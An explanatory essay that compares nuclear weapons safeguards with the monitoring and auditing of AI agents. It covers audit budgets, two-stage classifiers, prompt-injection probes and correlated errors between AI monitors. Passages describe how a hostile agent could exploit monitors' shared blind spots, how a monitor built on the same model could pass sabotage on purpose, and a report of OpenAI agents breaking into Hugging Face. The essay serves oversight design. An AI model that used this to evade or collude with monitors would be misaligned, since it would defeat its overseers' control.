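The nuclear calculation is possible because a bomb requires a known quantity of material, which fixes *D*. An operator of AI agents has no such figure. Leaking a customer database might take a thousand small acts or a single command, and the operator must decide which the audits should catch. The agency's targets also involved judgement. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, an advisory group proposed the first numerical goals in 1977 as provisional guidelines rather than requirements, and the agency accepted them on that basis.

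### What OpenAI spends on monitoring

An audit budget also includes computing power. In August 2026, after its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI expanded its monitoring and temporarily paused some training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the extra computing for monitoring at roughly 20 percent of the inference being monitored (the computing used to run the models), though the figure varies substantially between workloads. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI will not pass the cost on to customers.

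The system limits the computing that audits need by running lightweight detectors on everything and sending only the suspicious parts to automated investigators, which use more computing. The total then depends on the detectors' false-alarm rate. Suppose the detectors use 5 percent as much computing as the work they monitor, and the investigators use three times as much as the work they re-examine. Auditing then uses 20 percent as much computing as the monitored work if the detectors pass on 5 percent of it, and 35 percent if they pass on 10 percent.

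In March 2026, OpenAI was monitoring 99.9 percent of its internal coding traffic and sending the more serious cases to human reviewers within 30 minutes. This monitoring applied only to coding agents. In August, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not monitored all the training and inference in which its models used tools. For models at least as capable as its Sol model, it now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and all evaluations that involve tools. For the more capable Astra, the requirement covers all inference with tools.

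The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system flags something worrying. The most urgent alerts go to the safety, security and research teams at once. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This policy puts "never" ahead of "always" when the evidence is unclear. However, an agent that acts every ten seconds could take 360 more actions in the hour before the pause.

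The 20 percent also doesn't include the people who review alerts. A team that handled one alert at a time and used the full half hour for each could handle 48 a day. If the system monitored a million actions a day, that would allow a false-alarm rate of about 0.005 percent for urgent alerts, so the automated stages would have to dismiss almost all actions before a person saw them.

### Why people miss rare threats

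The calculations so far treat an auditor's accuracy as fixed, but experiments on visual search suggest that it falls as harmful acts become rarer. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs of objects, and varied how often a tool was present. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when 1 percent did, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

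Professionals also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe gave breast imaging specialists the same cancers to find in two settings. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* reports that the specialists missed 30 percent of the cancers among ordinary clinical cases, where cancer is rare, and 12 percent when cancer was common.

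The effect may be even stronger for the rarest targets. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92 percent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. An auditor might therefore notice occasional data leaks but overlook a kind of sabotage that appears once a year.

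*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It found that when targets were rare, people remained about as good at telling them from other objects but raised their threshold for reporting one, demanding more evidence first. Under the cost-based rule in the previous section, the threshold should rise when the base rate falls, so this habit is sensible in everyday life. It becomes dangerous when a miss is so harmful that the threshold should have stayed low.

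The shift was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. Nearly all of that feedback confirmed that nothing was there, which probably taught people to expect nothing. Auditors might likewise become less vigilant if an operator tells them after each case that they were right to clear it.

These findings have limits. Caruso and colleagues found that smaller studies reported larger effects, which suggests that studies with weak results may have gone unpublished. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. Most experiments with rare targets used rates of 2 to 5 percent, far above any plausible rate of sabotage. Some misses are also slips by people used to pressing the "absent" button, who often catch them when given a chance to correct their last answer. An auditor who has to write a reason for each decision should make fewer such slips.

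Searching a picture is also different from reading a command. In Anthropic's tester study, people refused only 13.6 percent of dangerous commands. This fits the low-prevalence effect, but the study had no comparison group that saw dangerous commands often.

If the effect carries over to audits, a lower threshold has a drawback besides the extra work, because it makes harmful actions rarer among the cases auditors see. For the company with a million actions a day, the strict setting would send auditors more harmful actions than the lenient one, but also so many more false alarms that they might recognise a smaller share of the harmful ones. A random sample of unflagged actions is the hardest case, since an auditor could review it for months without seeing anything harmful.

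### Planting false threats

Airports address this by making threats appear more common than they are. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes Threat Image Projection, a system that many countries require. The system adds a fictitious gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a real traveller's bag. A screener who reports it learns at once that it was a test. Airports use the results mainly to train screeners and measure their performance, and a screener whose monthly score falls too low has to take remedial training.

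Becker and colleagues tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls, with a real T in 10 percent of 250 displays. Adding 50 displays with a planted T, followed by feedback, made the students better at finding the real Ts without noticeably increasing false alarms. In another experiment, where students searched for both Ts and Os, planting targets raised the detection rate from 68 to 76 percent.

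When every planted target was a T, students got better at finding Ts but not Os. Eye tracking showed that they examined about as many letters as before, but looked first at those that resembled the more common planted target. Similarly, auditors who see only planted data leaks may get better at finding data leaks but not spoiled safety tests. An operator would need to plant many kinds of harm, and even that wouldn't help auditors find the kinds nobody had imagined.

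Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven ways Wolfe and others had earlier tried to reduce the effect. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting known cases did not improve detection over having two people read each scan. Planting is therefore better supported as a way to measure auditors than as a way to improve them.

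Planting acts for auditors to find may be worthwhile just to measure their catch rate. If they find 80 of 100 planted acts, the 95 percent interval for that rate runs from about 71 to 87 percent, and the operator can use the estimate in the random-audit formula. The operator must also make sure that nobody outside the audit mistakes a planted act for a real one. In 1979, NORAD sent up fighters after a simulated attack appeared on its live warning screens.

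Planted acts also use up audits. An operator with 100 audits a week and 10,000 acts might spend 70 on the most suspicious acts, 20 on random ones and 10 on planted ones. The monitor's false-alarm rate could then be only about 0.7 percent. After a year, the operator could use the 520 planted acts to estimate the auditors' catch rate to within about 4 percentage points. If the 1,040 random audits found no harm, the operator could conclude that less than about 0.3 percent of the acts the monitor did not flag were harmful. However, the random audits would add very little protection, because they would have about a 4 percent chance of selecting any of twenty harmful acts and would deter only a violator who stood to lose about 500 times as much as it could gain.

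## Combining checks to reduce both errors

Moving a monitor's threshold to fit an audit budget reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. To reduce both, the operator needs a better monitor, more information about each action, or a second check that makes different mistakes.

Nuclear engineers had drawn the same distinction by October 1961, when Sandia Corporation's *Nuclear Weapon Safety* disputed the view that weapons could become safer only by becoming less ready for use. The report granted that giving up readiness was an easy way to gain safety, but argued that good design could sometimes add safety with almost no effect on readiness. Added safety could even improve readiness, because a military can keep safer weapons on higher alert.

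### Two approvers, or three

Suppose that each approver refuses 1 percent of valid orders and passes 1 percent of invalid ones, and that their mistakes are independent. If an order needs approval from two people, an invalid order passes only when both are wrong, with probability 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01 percent. A valid order fails when either person refuses it, with probability 1 − 0.99², or 1.99 percent. If one approval out of two is enough, an invalid order passes 1.99 percent of the time and a valid order fails 0.01 percent of the time.

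A majority vote of three approvers is wrong if exactly two of them err, which can happen in three ways, or if all three err. The probability is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03 percent, for both valid and invalid orders.

| Rule | Valid orders refused | Invalid orders passed |
|---|---|---|
| One approver | 1% | 1% |
| Both of two | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Either of two | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |

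Requiring both approvals still increases one error to reduce the other, but wrongful refusals only double while wrongful approvals fall to a hundredth of their rate with one approver. The majority vote cuts both errors to about a thirtieth, but the organisation has to pay for a third approver and wait for at least two answers.

A majority vote helps only if each approver is right more than half the time. If three approvers err independently, each with probability *p*, the majority errs with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³, which is larger than *p* when *p* is above one half. The paid testers in Anthropic's August study approved 86.4 percent of dangerous commands. A majority vote of three such testers, voting independently, would approve about 95 percent of them. Requiring all three to approve would still let through about 65 percent.

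### Missile crews and coded locks

Under the two-person rule, an action can go ahead only if both approvers agree. This makes unauthorised actions much harder, but one absent or unwilling person can block a valid action. In a Minuteman missile crew, two officers must compare a launch order's code with one they keep in a safe with two locks, and agree that the order is genuine. They must then turn their keys together, and a crew in another launch control centre must do the same.

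This arrangement combines a strict rule within each crew with a more lenient rule across crews. Suppose that five control centres are linked and any two crews can launch. If each officer has the 1 percent error rates from the table, a crew refuses a valid order 1.99 percent of the time and acts on an invalid one 0.01 percent of the time. A valid order then fails only if at least four crews refuse it, which happens less than once in a million valid orders. An invalid order succeeds only if at least two crews act on it, which happens about once in ten million invalid orders. The spare crews also help the force survive an attack. If two centres were destroyed, a valid order would still fail only about 0.12 percent of the time.

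No real force could rely on such figures, because all the crews receive the same order. If a commander with advance authority sent an illegitimate order, all ten officers could launch while following the procedure perfectly.

The coded lock, or permissive action link, requires approval from someone outside the room who holds the code. Unlike the two-person rule, it covers the case where everyone in the room wants the weapon to go off. Sandia Corporation warned that existing procedures might work less well against deliberate acts than against accidents because a whole group might be involved. Remotely operated coded switches would give considerable protection against such a group. But the engineers cautioned that an enemy might find a way to use the switches to disable a significant part of the arsenal. Spare weapons offer little help if they all depend on the same source of codes.

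Changing the lock itself can also reduce both errors. Suppose it has a six-digit code and allows one attempt. A random guess has a one in a million chance of opening it, and an authorised crew that mistypes the code 1 percent of the time gets locked out once in a hundred. Allowing three attempts raises the intruder's chance to three in a million, but cuts the crew's chance of a lockout to one in a million if its typing errors are independent. A longer code would more than offset the intruder's extra guesses. American locks went from four digits to six and later twelve, and the later types limit the number of attempts.

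### Two kinds of sensor

Missile warning officers look for confirmation from two kinds of sensor. A fire on the ground might register as a launch on a heat-sensing satellite, but it would not produce a track on radar, which detects the missiles themselves. If each kind of sensor gave a false alarm on one day in a hundred, independently of the other, both would do so on the same day about once in 27 years.

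Waiting for both sensors makes the Always requirement harder to meet. A failure of either sensor would leave a real attack unconfirmed, and a radar can't detect a distant missile until it rises above the horizon, some minutes after a satellite could have seen the launch. This delay matters because, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* points out, leaders have only a few minutes to identify an error and call off a retaliatory attack. Graded conferences ease the problem because only the more drastic steps have to wait for confirmation.

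The sensors' data also has to reach the decision-makers through separate channels. Extra sensors feeding NORAD's computers would not have prevented the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, which arose in the computers themselves. Direct lines from the sensors to other command posts revealed that the 1979 alarm was false.

### Strong links and weak links

Warhead designers apply the both-of-two rule to switches. *Nuclear Warhead Safety* (Drell, Foster and Townes, 1990), a report for the House Armed Services Committee, describes a system that entered the American stockpile in 1977. A barrier surrounds the electrical parts that are critical to detonation. Power for arming and firing can pass through the barrier only at switches called strong links, which stay open until the right input closes them. One strong link needs a coded input from the operator, and the other needs the motion of a proper flight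 to the target.

Tests and analysis indicated that one strong link would keep the warhead isolated in all but one in a thousand accidents, so designers used two to reach the Walske limit of one in a million. The two links respond to different inputs, so one event is less likely to close both. A bomb that falls off an aircraft may experience something like a proper flight, but the fall doesn't supply the operator's code.

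A hot enough fire could eventually defeat the strong links. Designers therefore add a weak link, such as a capacitor in the firing circuit, that the warhead needs to detonate but that fails at a lower temperature. They place it close to the strong links so that the same heat reaches all of them. The two strong links should fail independently of each other, but the weak link has to fail before either of them in the same fire.

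The weak link does little harm to the Always requirement, because nobody expects a bomb to work after it has burned. The strong links add a small risk of duds. If each failed to close in one of every thousand proper uses, about 0.2 percent of warheads would fail for that reason. Drell and colleagues considered the system relatively simple and inexpensive, yet only about half of the stockpile had it in 1990.

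Other safety improvements required a larger sacrifice. Conventional high explosive can detonate in an impact at about 100 miles per hour, while a less sensitive kind withstands impacts up to about 1,200. But the less sensitive kind has only about two thirds as much energy per pound. Using it on the Trident II submarine missile would have meant warheads with a lower yield, about 10 percent less range, or seven warheads instead of eight. In 1983 the United States chose the conventional explosive, partly because submarines kept the missiles isolated from the public.

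### The W47 warhead

A safety device on the W47, the warhead of the Polaris submarine missile, undermined the Always requirement far more than its designers expected. *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture* (Miller, Brown and Alonso, 1987) describes the case from within the Livermore laboratory, which designed the warhead. Livermore had not made the W47 one-point safe by 1958, when the United States suspended nuclear testing. A safer design would have needed more tests, so the designers instead added a mechanical device that prevented a nuclear explosion in an accident and had to move out of the way when the warhead was armed. Other weapons had used such devices successfully, and the designers were fully confident in this one.

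Corrosion then began to jam the mechanism. When engineers examined a sample of warheads, many of the devices failed to complete arming. Miller and colleagues write that "a large fraction" of the W47 warheads would have been duds, and that the number was growing as the warheads aged. They give no percentage, but later estimates range from half to three quarters.

A full test in May 1962 had not revealed the problem. The submarine *Ethan Allen* fired a Polaris missile with a live warhead at a target area in the Pacific, and the W47 worked perfectly despite its safety device, as the military history blog Naval Gazing (2021) notes. But by the convention used earlier, one success in one trial rules out only a dud rate above 95 percent. The test also couldn't show how many devices would jam after several more years of corrosion.

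The engineers found no workable repair for the mechanism. Removing it would have again traded one requirement for the other, because the warheads would have been more reliable but could have produced a nuclear explosion in a crash. Instead, they replaced the primary, the fission stage that sets off the rest of the warhead, with one already known to be one-point safe. A nuclear test confirmed that the new combination worked. The new primary reduced both errors because it met the Never requirement without a moving part that could jam.

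### A monitor with two stages

Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code also combines two decisions, but both stages must agree to block an action rather than to approve one. If each stage independently made both kinds of error 1 percent of the time, together they would block only 0.01 percent of harmless actions but miss 1.99 percent of harmful ones. A launch crew's rule has the opposite effect because either officer can stop the launch.

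A second stage that reviews only the first stage's flags can't raise the false-alarm rate or lower the miss rate, whether or not the two stages' errors are independent. Let *f* be the share of harmless actions that the first stage flags, and *u* the share of those flags that the second stage upholds. The final false-alarm rate is *f* × *u*, which can't exceed *f*. If the first stage misses a share *m* of harmful actions and the second releases a share *v* of the harmful actions that the first flagged, the final miss rate is *m* + (1 − *m*) × *v*, which can't be lower than *m*. The March rates give a *u* of about 5 percent and a *v* of about 11 percent, so the second stage removes about 95 percent of the false flags and about 11 percent of the correct ones.

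That is a good ratio, but combining the stages may have contributed little to it. According to Anthropic, both stages receive the same input apart from the final instruction. The first stage might flag everything the second would block on its own. The pair would then have the same error rates as the second stage alone, and the first stage would only save computation by clearing most actions before they reach the second. To check this, outsiders would need the second stage's error rates on all actions, which Anthropic does not report.

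Anthropic also uses a separate probe to look for planted instructions in the web pages, files and command results that the agent reads. The classifier is not given this material. To succeed, an attacker must get the instructions past the probe and also make the agent issue a command that the classifier accepts as something the user wanted. Anthropic considers this significantly harder than defeating either check alone. When the probe flags something, it only adds a warning to what the agent reads, so a false alarm interrupts less work than a block would.

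### When checks fail together

All the large gains in these calculations depend on the errors being independent. Suppose instead that each approver still errs 1 percent of the time, but one error in ten has a cause that misleads every approver at once, such as a convincing forgery. The probability that two approvers both pass an invalid order is then about 0.1 percent + (0.9 percent)², or 0.11 percent, which is eleven times the figure for independent approvers.

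| Share of errors with a common cause | Invalid orders passed, both must approve | Valid orders refused, both must approve | Either error, two of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 1.99% | 0.03% |
| 1% | 0.02% | 1.98% | 0.04% |
| 10% | 0.11% | 1.89% | 0.12% |
| 50% | 0.50% | 1.50% | 0.51% |
| All | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Wrongful refusals fall slightly as more errors coincide, but the protection against invalid orders disappears much faster. Adding approvers doesn't restore it. If one error in ten is shared, even requiring ten approvers to agree would let through 0.1 percent of invalid orders.

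In 1961, a bomber broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and its two hydrogen bombs fell. One bomb's fall was similar enough to a deliberate drop to operate several of the devices meant to distinguish a deliberate drop from an accident. The National Security Archive cites Sandia's later conclusion that a single switch in the "safe" position had prevented a major catastrophe. Counting the safeguards on that bomb would have greatly overstated its safety, because one event could defeat most of them.

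Whole types of weapon can share a fault too. Miller and colleagues list seven warhead designs, from two laboratories, that proved unexpectedly sensitive to the radioactive ageing of their materials. An aged B43 bomb gave only half its expected yield. Miller and colleagues also warned that modern designs had many features in common, including explosives and detonators, so a fault in one type of warhead might also affect the type meant to fill in for it.

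Miller and colleagues were arguing for continued nuclear testing, and another 1987 report, Ray Kidder's *Maintaining the US stockpile of nuclear weapons*, contested their case. Kidder reviewed the problems with 14 designs that advocates of testing often cited, and concluded that these problems had little if any relevance to the reliability of the 1987 stockpile. Miller and colleagues agreed that the ageing problem had long been solved and thought another like it much less likely. The disagreement is therefore about how much risk remained, and the older cases are still examples of shared failure.

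AI models seem especially prone to shared errors, probably because developers train them on similar data with similar methods. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means that the errors rise and fall together perfectly. For rare errors like those in the table, the correlation roughly equals the share of errors with a common cause. If two monitors each missed 1 percent of harmful acts, both would miss about 0.77 percent of acts at a correlation of 0.77, and about 0.2 percent at a correlation of 0.2. Forecasting is a different task from spotting sabotage, so these figures only illustrate how much shared errors could reduce the benefit of a second monitor.

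Buying the second monitor from another developer should help somewhat. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models make the same mistakes more often if they come from the same developer or share a base architecture. But more accurate models also shared more errors, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that mistakes become more similar as capability rises. Question difficulty explained little of that trend. Upgrading both monitors may therefore reduce the errors of each but lose some of the benefit of having two.

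Human reviewers may miss many of the same dangerous commands as an AI monitor, which limits their value as a second check. In Anthropic's tester study, the testers refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed. If their errors had been independent of the classifier's, their overall refusal rate of 13.6 percent implies that they would have refused about 16. Blocking a command whenever either objected would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. Some commands were probably harder for anyone to recognise as dangerous. This is a rough comparison because the numbers are small.

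Incentives can also make checks err on the same cases. Two auditors under pressure to clear the same queue may both skim the long cases, and an auditor who knows a colleague has already approved a case has less reason to look closely. An operator can hide the first auditor's verdict from the second and avoid rewarding both for speed. If a monitor runs on the same model as the agent it watches, and that model is hostile, the monitor might let sabotage through on purpose, in which case a second copy of the monitor would add almost no protection.

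Even monitors with independent errors share some blind spots. If each of two monitors misses 10 percent of the ways to do some harm, about 1 percent will get past both, and a hostile agent could exploit those repeatedly.

Operators can measure how much two checks overlap by running the second check on the harmful acts that the first one missed. If they stage 10,000 harmful acts and the first check misses 1 percent, they have 100 acts for the second. A second check with the same miss rate would miss about one of the 100 if its errors were independent of the first's. If it misses 40 instead, the two checks together miss 0.4 percent of harmful acts, which is 40 times the rate expected from independent checks.

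## Pressure to loosen nuclear controls

Combining checks reduces both kinds of error only while each check stays in force. In the American nuclear force, commanders who had to keep weapons ready often resisted new checks or found ways to keep those checks from slowing a launch. The everyday pressure on commanders came mostly from the Always requirement, because an exercise exposes a slow crew within minutes, while a weakened safeguard may have no visible effect for decades.

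### Objections to coded locks

In late 1960, members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured NATO bases in Europe and concluded that American custody of the nuclear weapons there was little more than symbolic. Their scientific advisers proposed a coded lock that would keep a weapon useless if an unstable ally or rebel officers seized it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness. Sandia's engineers disputed this in 1961.

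President Kennedy ordered the locks in June 1962. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) covered every nuclear weapon sent to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held it. In an attached memo, the science adviser Jerome Wiesner listed four possible aims for a lock, from the easiest to the hardest:

1. Stop a single deranged person.
2. Meet the legal and political requirements for American control.
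3. Prevent unauthorised use by American or allied troops during a crisis or a battle.
4. Keep a weapon from working for anyone who captured it.

Wiesner thought the available hardware would help with most of these, but that a captured weapon would be secure only if it destroyed itself when someone tried to bypass the lock.

Three months later, General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, met the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. He accepted locks where foreign troops might get hold of a weapon, but doubted that weapons entirely in American hands needed them. He argued that communications would be tenuous in a nuclear war, and that American forces might find their weapons "inoperative" because an explosion had destroyed a headquarters. The committee's chairman, Chet Holifield, largely agreed. The committee had promoted locks as protection against foreigners and saboteurs, and Holifield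 thought that on American ships they would only cause delay.

Wiesner's memo contains a partial answer to Lemnitzer. Any channel that could carry the order to fire could also carry the code, so a crew with a valid order would normally have both. Lemnitzer's objection was much stronger for commanders who might have to act without a new order. Wiesner pointed out that in an emergency the government could release the code to the American custodian in the field. The weapon would then be as ready to use as it had been without a lock, but the lock would no longer protect it.

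The locks spread slowly beyond Europe, and missile submarines did not get them until 1997. Mel Lyman, a retired Navy captain, explains the delay in an article for the Naval Submarine League. The Navy had argued for years that a lock would be redundant because a submarine launch needed so many people. A commission set up in 1992 dismissed the idea of a rogue crew but still recommended locks. With the Cold War over, it was willing to accept slightly less readiness. A second code from outside the submarine would also make the captain more confident that an order was genuine.

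The Navy's designers gave up very little readiness. The system could not delay a launch, lengthen the launch message or make the missiles less reliable. The captain needs a key that is kept in a safe with two combination locks. Either lock opens the safe, so one jammed lock can't stop a launch. The crew derives the combination from the launch message while carrying out other steps. This isn't strictly a permissive action link, because it secures one part of the launch system rather than each weapon.

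### Permission given in advance

Some commanders had permission to fire without a new order. Eisenhower wrote parts of the instructions for this advance delegation and asked the Secretary of Defense to make sure every commander understood them the same way. Feaver and Geers report that up to seven senior commanders held such authority between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations.

Eisenhower had reason to worry about how commanders would read the instructions. In 1957, General Curtis LeMay, who had long led the Strategic Air Command, told a presidential commission that if Soviet aircraft were massing for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off. The instructions were for emergencies that left no time for a presidential decision, but LeMay was describing a decision to strike first.

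The authority also spread downwards. Daniel Ellsberg, who studied nuclear command for the government, later wrote that the commander in the Pacific lost contact with Washington for part of every day and had passed the authority on to subordinates with similar communication problems. Each additional person with the authority adds some risk. For example, if each of seven commanders had a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of misusing it, the chance of at least one misuse in 20 years would be about 13 percent.

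Instructions written in advance can also be wrong for the actual emergency. Under a plan called Furtherance, if the president had died or disappeared in an attack, the United States would have launched a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, even if only one of them had attacked. In October 1968, President Johnson's advisers recommended limiting the response to the country responsible and answering a conventional attack without nuclear weapons. Feaver and Geers think advance delegation is easier to defend for air-defence weapons. These weapons have little time to work, and they would explode mostly over American and Canadian territory, which makes escalation less likely.

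Soviet leaders also feared losing their command system to a first strike, but Blair (2014) writes that they refused to delegate launch authority. They dug deep command bunkers, built a "dead hand" system to automate retaliation, and adopted launch on warning. These choices avoided the risk of a disobedient general but increased the risk from faulty machines and false alarms.

The United States reportedly planned to withdraw at least some of its delegations in 1976. Whether any remain is secret.

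### Were the Minuteman codes all zeros?

Kennedy's order did not cover the Minuteman, the main American land-based missile, because those missiles stood in silos in the United States. Kennedy's Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, nevertheless believed that the Minuteman had locks. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, Blair (2004) describes McNamara as "absolutely shocked and outraged" when Blair told him that the Strategic Air Command had installed the locks but set all their codes to zeros.

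Bruce Blair was a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s. By his account, every crew knew the combination, and the launch checklist required them to make sure nobody had dialled in any other digits. The command worried less about an unauthorised launch than about a lock interfering with a real order. It switched to secret codes only in 1977.

Congress later asked the Air Force whether this was true. In January 2014 the Air Force replied that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman, which means making the missile ready to accept a launch command, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). It added that the control centres do not store the codes, according to Commonplace Facts (2020).

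In response, Blair (2015) cited a 1973 Minuteman manual that lists 00000000 as the normal setting of the code switches. Under the launch checklist, crews turned a switch to enable the missiles without entering any code, and a step for entering one first appears in the 1978 manual. The strongest evidence he cited is the Strategic Air Command's own history for 1977, which says the command had to end the control centre's "independent launch capability" by removing the enabling code. This implies that the centre had held the code until then.

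The Air Force's denial may still be literally true. According to the manual, turning the switch made a "secure code" available to the launch equipment, so the zeros may have been a resting position while the equipment supplied the real code. But the crews could unlock their missiles without receiving anything from outside, which is the part of Blair's claim that matters for the Never requirement.

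Two other objections are weaker. Maggelet (2019), in *US Nuclear Weapons Not On "Hair Trigger" Alert*, objects that the panel has only six code wheels, too few for eight zeros. But Blair reproduces a picture from the 1973 manual that shows eight switches. The panel installed in 1977 was normally set to "P7" repeated six times, so Maggelet may have been thinking of the newer panel.

In *The secret code is 00000000*, the computer security researcher Bellovin (2004) notes that Blair confused permissive action links, which are inside the weapon, with controls on the missile. Bellovin wasn't surprised by the all-zero code, because the Pentagon feared a lock might prevent a valid launch. Bellovin also thought that permissive action links had nothing to do with American launch officers. That claim seems too strong for the weapons in Europe, since Wiesner's third aim included preventing unauthorised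 use by American troops.

A launch still needed two crews, each following the two-person rule, so one officer could not start a war alone. But the zeros removed the only check on a group of crews acting together.

Blair's accounts of what changed in 1977 differ in emphasis. The 2004 column describes Blair's own campaign, which included a 1977 article warning that terrorists might seize a control centre. According to the Strategic Air Command's history, the command wanted to save money by using fewer crews, each on duty more often, so it decided to let one officer sleep during a shift. That weakened the two-person rule, and the outside code made up for it. If the history is right, the change came from a plan to cut staff, after 15 years in which concern about unauthorised launch had failed to bring it about.

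### The end of the airborne alert

In the early 1960s, the Strategic Air Command kept about a dozen bombers carrying nuclear weapons in the air at all times in case of a surprise attack. In January 1966, one of these bombers collided with another plane over Palomares, Spain. Seven airmen died, one of the four hydrogen bombs lay on the seabed for 80 days, and Spain banned flights carrying nuclear weapons over its territory.

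McNamara wanted to end the airborne alert that year. New radars gave earlier warning of an attack, missiles could do much of the bombers' work, and the flights cost more than $100 million a year. The Joint Chiefs objected, and the two sides compromised on four flights a day.

One of the remaining bombers circled over the warning radar at Thule in Greenland. If the radar went silent, the bomber's crew could report whether the base had been attacked or had only lost its communications. On 21 January 1968, foam cushions a crew member had stowed near a heating vent caught fire, and the bomber crashed onto the sea ice near the base. The conventional explosive in all four of its hydrogen bombs detonated and scattered plutonium, but caused no nuclear explosion. Denmark, which governed Greenland, officially allowed no nuclear weapons on its territory, so the crash was also a diplomatic embarrassment.

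The Strategic Air Command took nuclear weapons off the flights the next day, and Maggelet confirms that American bombers have not flown airborne alert missions since 1968. The accidents probably would not have ended the practice so quickly if the military had still depended on it. After Palomares, when the Joint Chiefs still defended the flights, the government cut their number by only two thirds. The second accident, at Thule, angered another ally when missiles had already weakened the case for the flights.

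### Six warheads leave Minot

The Air Force's later failures had less to do with preparing for war. After the Cold War, nuclear work lost prestige and funding, and the people doing it had less reason to follow every step.

In August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota were sending old cruise missiles to Barksdale in Louisiana. They should have removed the nuclear warheads from all the missiles but left them on six. They loaded these six under one wing of a bomber and six missiles with dummy warheads under the other. The bomber stood at Minot overnight without the guard that nuclear weapons require, then flew to Louisiana. Nobody noticed the warheads for about 36 hours.

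The rules required checks by the airmen who took the missiles out of storage, those who towed them, those who loaded them and the bomber's navigator. But the ground crews skipped their checks or did them badly, and the navigator inspected only the wing with the dummies. Every check failed because they all wrongly believed this was a routine shipment of unarmed missiles.

The Air Force's inquiry found that an informal schedule had replaced the official one for tracking the missiles, and that respect for the handling rules had eroded at both bases. A Defense Science Board panel led by retired general Larry Welch traced the problem to more than a decade of declining attention to nuclear work by senior leaders. In 2008, a task force under former Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger reached a similar conclusion and found that the work had also lost resources and expertise. An airman who skipped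 a check saved time and, on almost any other day, would have suffered no consequences.

### Perfect scores at Malmstrom

At Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, missile officers had the opposite problem, too much pressure to look perfect. In January 2014, investigators looking into drug use found that officers were sharing answers to their monthly tests. They first identified 34 cheaters, and 92 officers eventually lost their certification, according to NTI's *Cheating, Drugs, and the Nuclear Codes*. That was nearly half of the launch officers at the base.

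The pass mark was 90 percent, but the Air Force's inquiry found that commanders treated 100 percent as the real standard and used the scores to decide who got promoted. Most of the officers who cheated could have passed without cheating. But even a very good officer could rarely get perfect scores consistently without help. On a 30-question test, an officer with a 97 percent chance of answering each question correctly will pass about 99 percent of the time but get a perfect score only about 40 percent of the time. The chance of six perfect scores in a row is about 0.4 percent.

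Cheating also made the tests useless to the commanders. With nearly everyone scoring 100 percent, they could not tell which officers knew the procedures or which procedures needed more training. The scores no longer measured whether the crews were meeting the Never requirement, although they looked like evidence that the crews were.

The Arms Control Association reported that Deborah Lee James, the Secretary of the Air Force, criticised the onerous testing and suggested bonuses and medals for missile officers. The Air Force also made the tests pass or fail, so a perfect score no longer counted for more than a near-perfect one. Some former missile officers doubted that bonuses would help, because they saw the job as a career dead end.

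### Assertive and delegative control

Feaver distinguishes between assertive control of nuclear weapons, in which political leaders keep the ability to use them, and delegative control, in which leaders pass that ability to military commanders. Before 1977, the Minuteman force was closer to delegative control than McNamara realised.

Arceneaux (2015), in *Rethinking Command & Control Systems in Emerging Nuclear Nations*, explains how to tell assertive control from delegative control. A state with assertive control stores its warheads apart from its missiles, uses coded locks and sets detailed procedures. A state with delegative control keeps its weapons assembled, uses few locks and leaves more to the commander's judgement.

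Feaver expected states to delegate more when they might have to fire quickly. In peacetime, almost any attempt to use a weapon would be unauthorised, so a strict lock does little harm to the Always requirement. During a crisis, war becomes more likely and the capital may come under attack, so the lock is more likely to block a use the leaders would have wanted. Every extra step also takes time they may not have. But frightened officers are also more likely to misread events in a crisis, so leaders delegate control when mistakes are especially dangerous.

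Arceneaux tested Feaver's theory on India and Pakistan and found little evidence that urgency had the effect it predicts. The two countries share a border, and each faces a stronger neighbour. Yet India's civilian agencies keep the warheads separate from the military's missiles, while Pakistan's army can assemble weapons quickly and has reportedly delegated authority to field commanders in crises. Pakistan was also wary of American lock technology, partly because it feared the locks would disable its arsenal.

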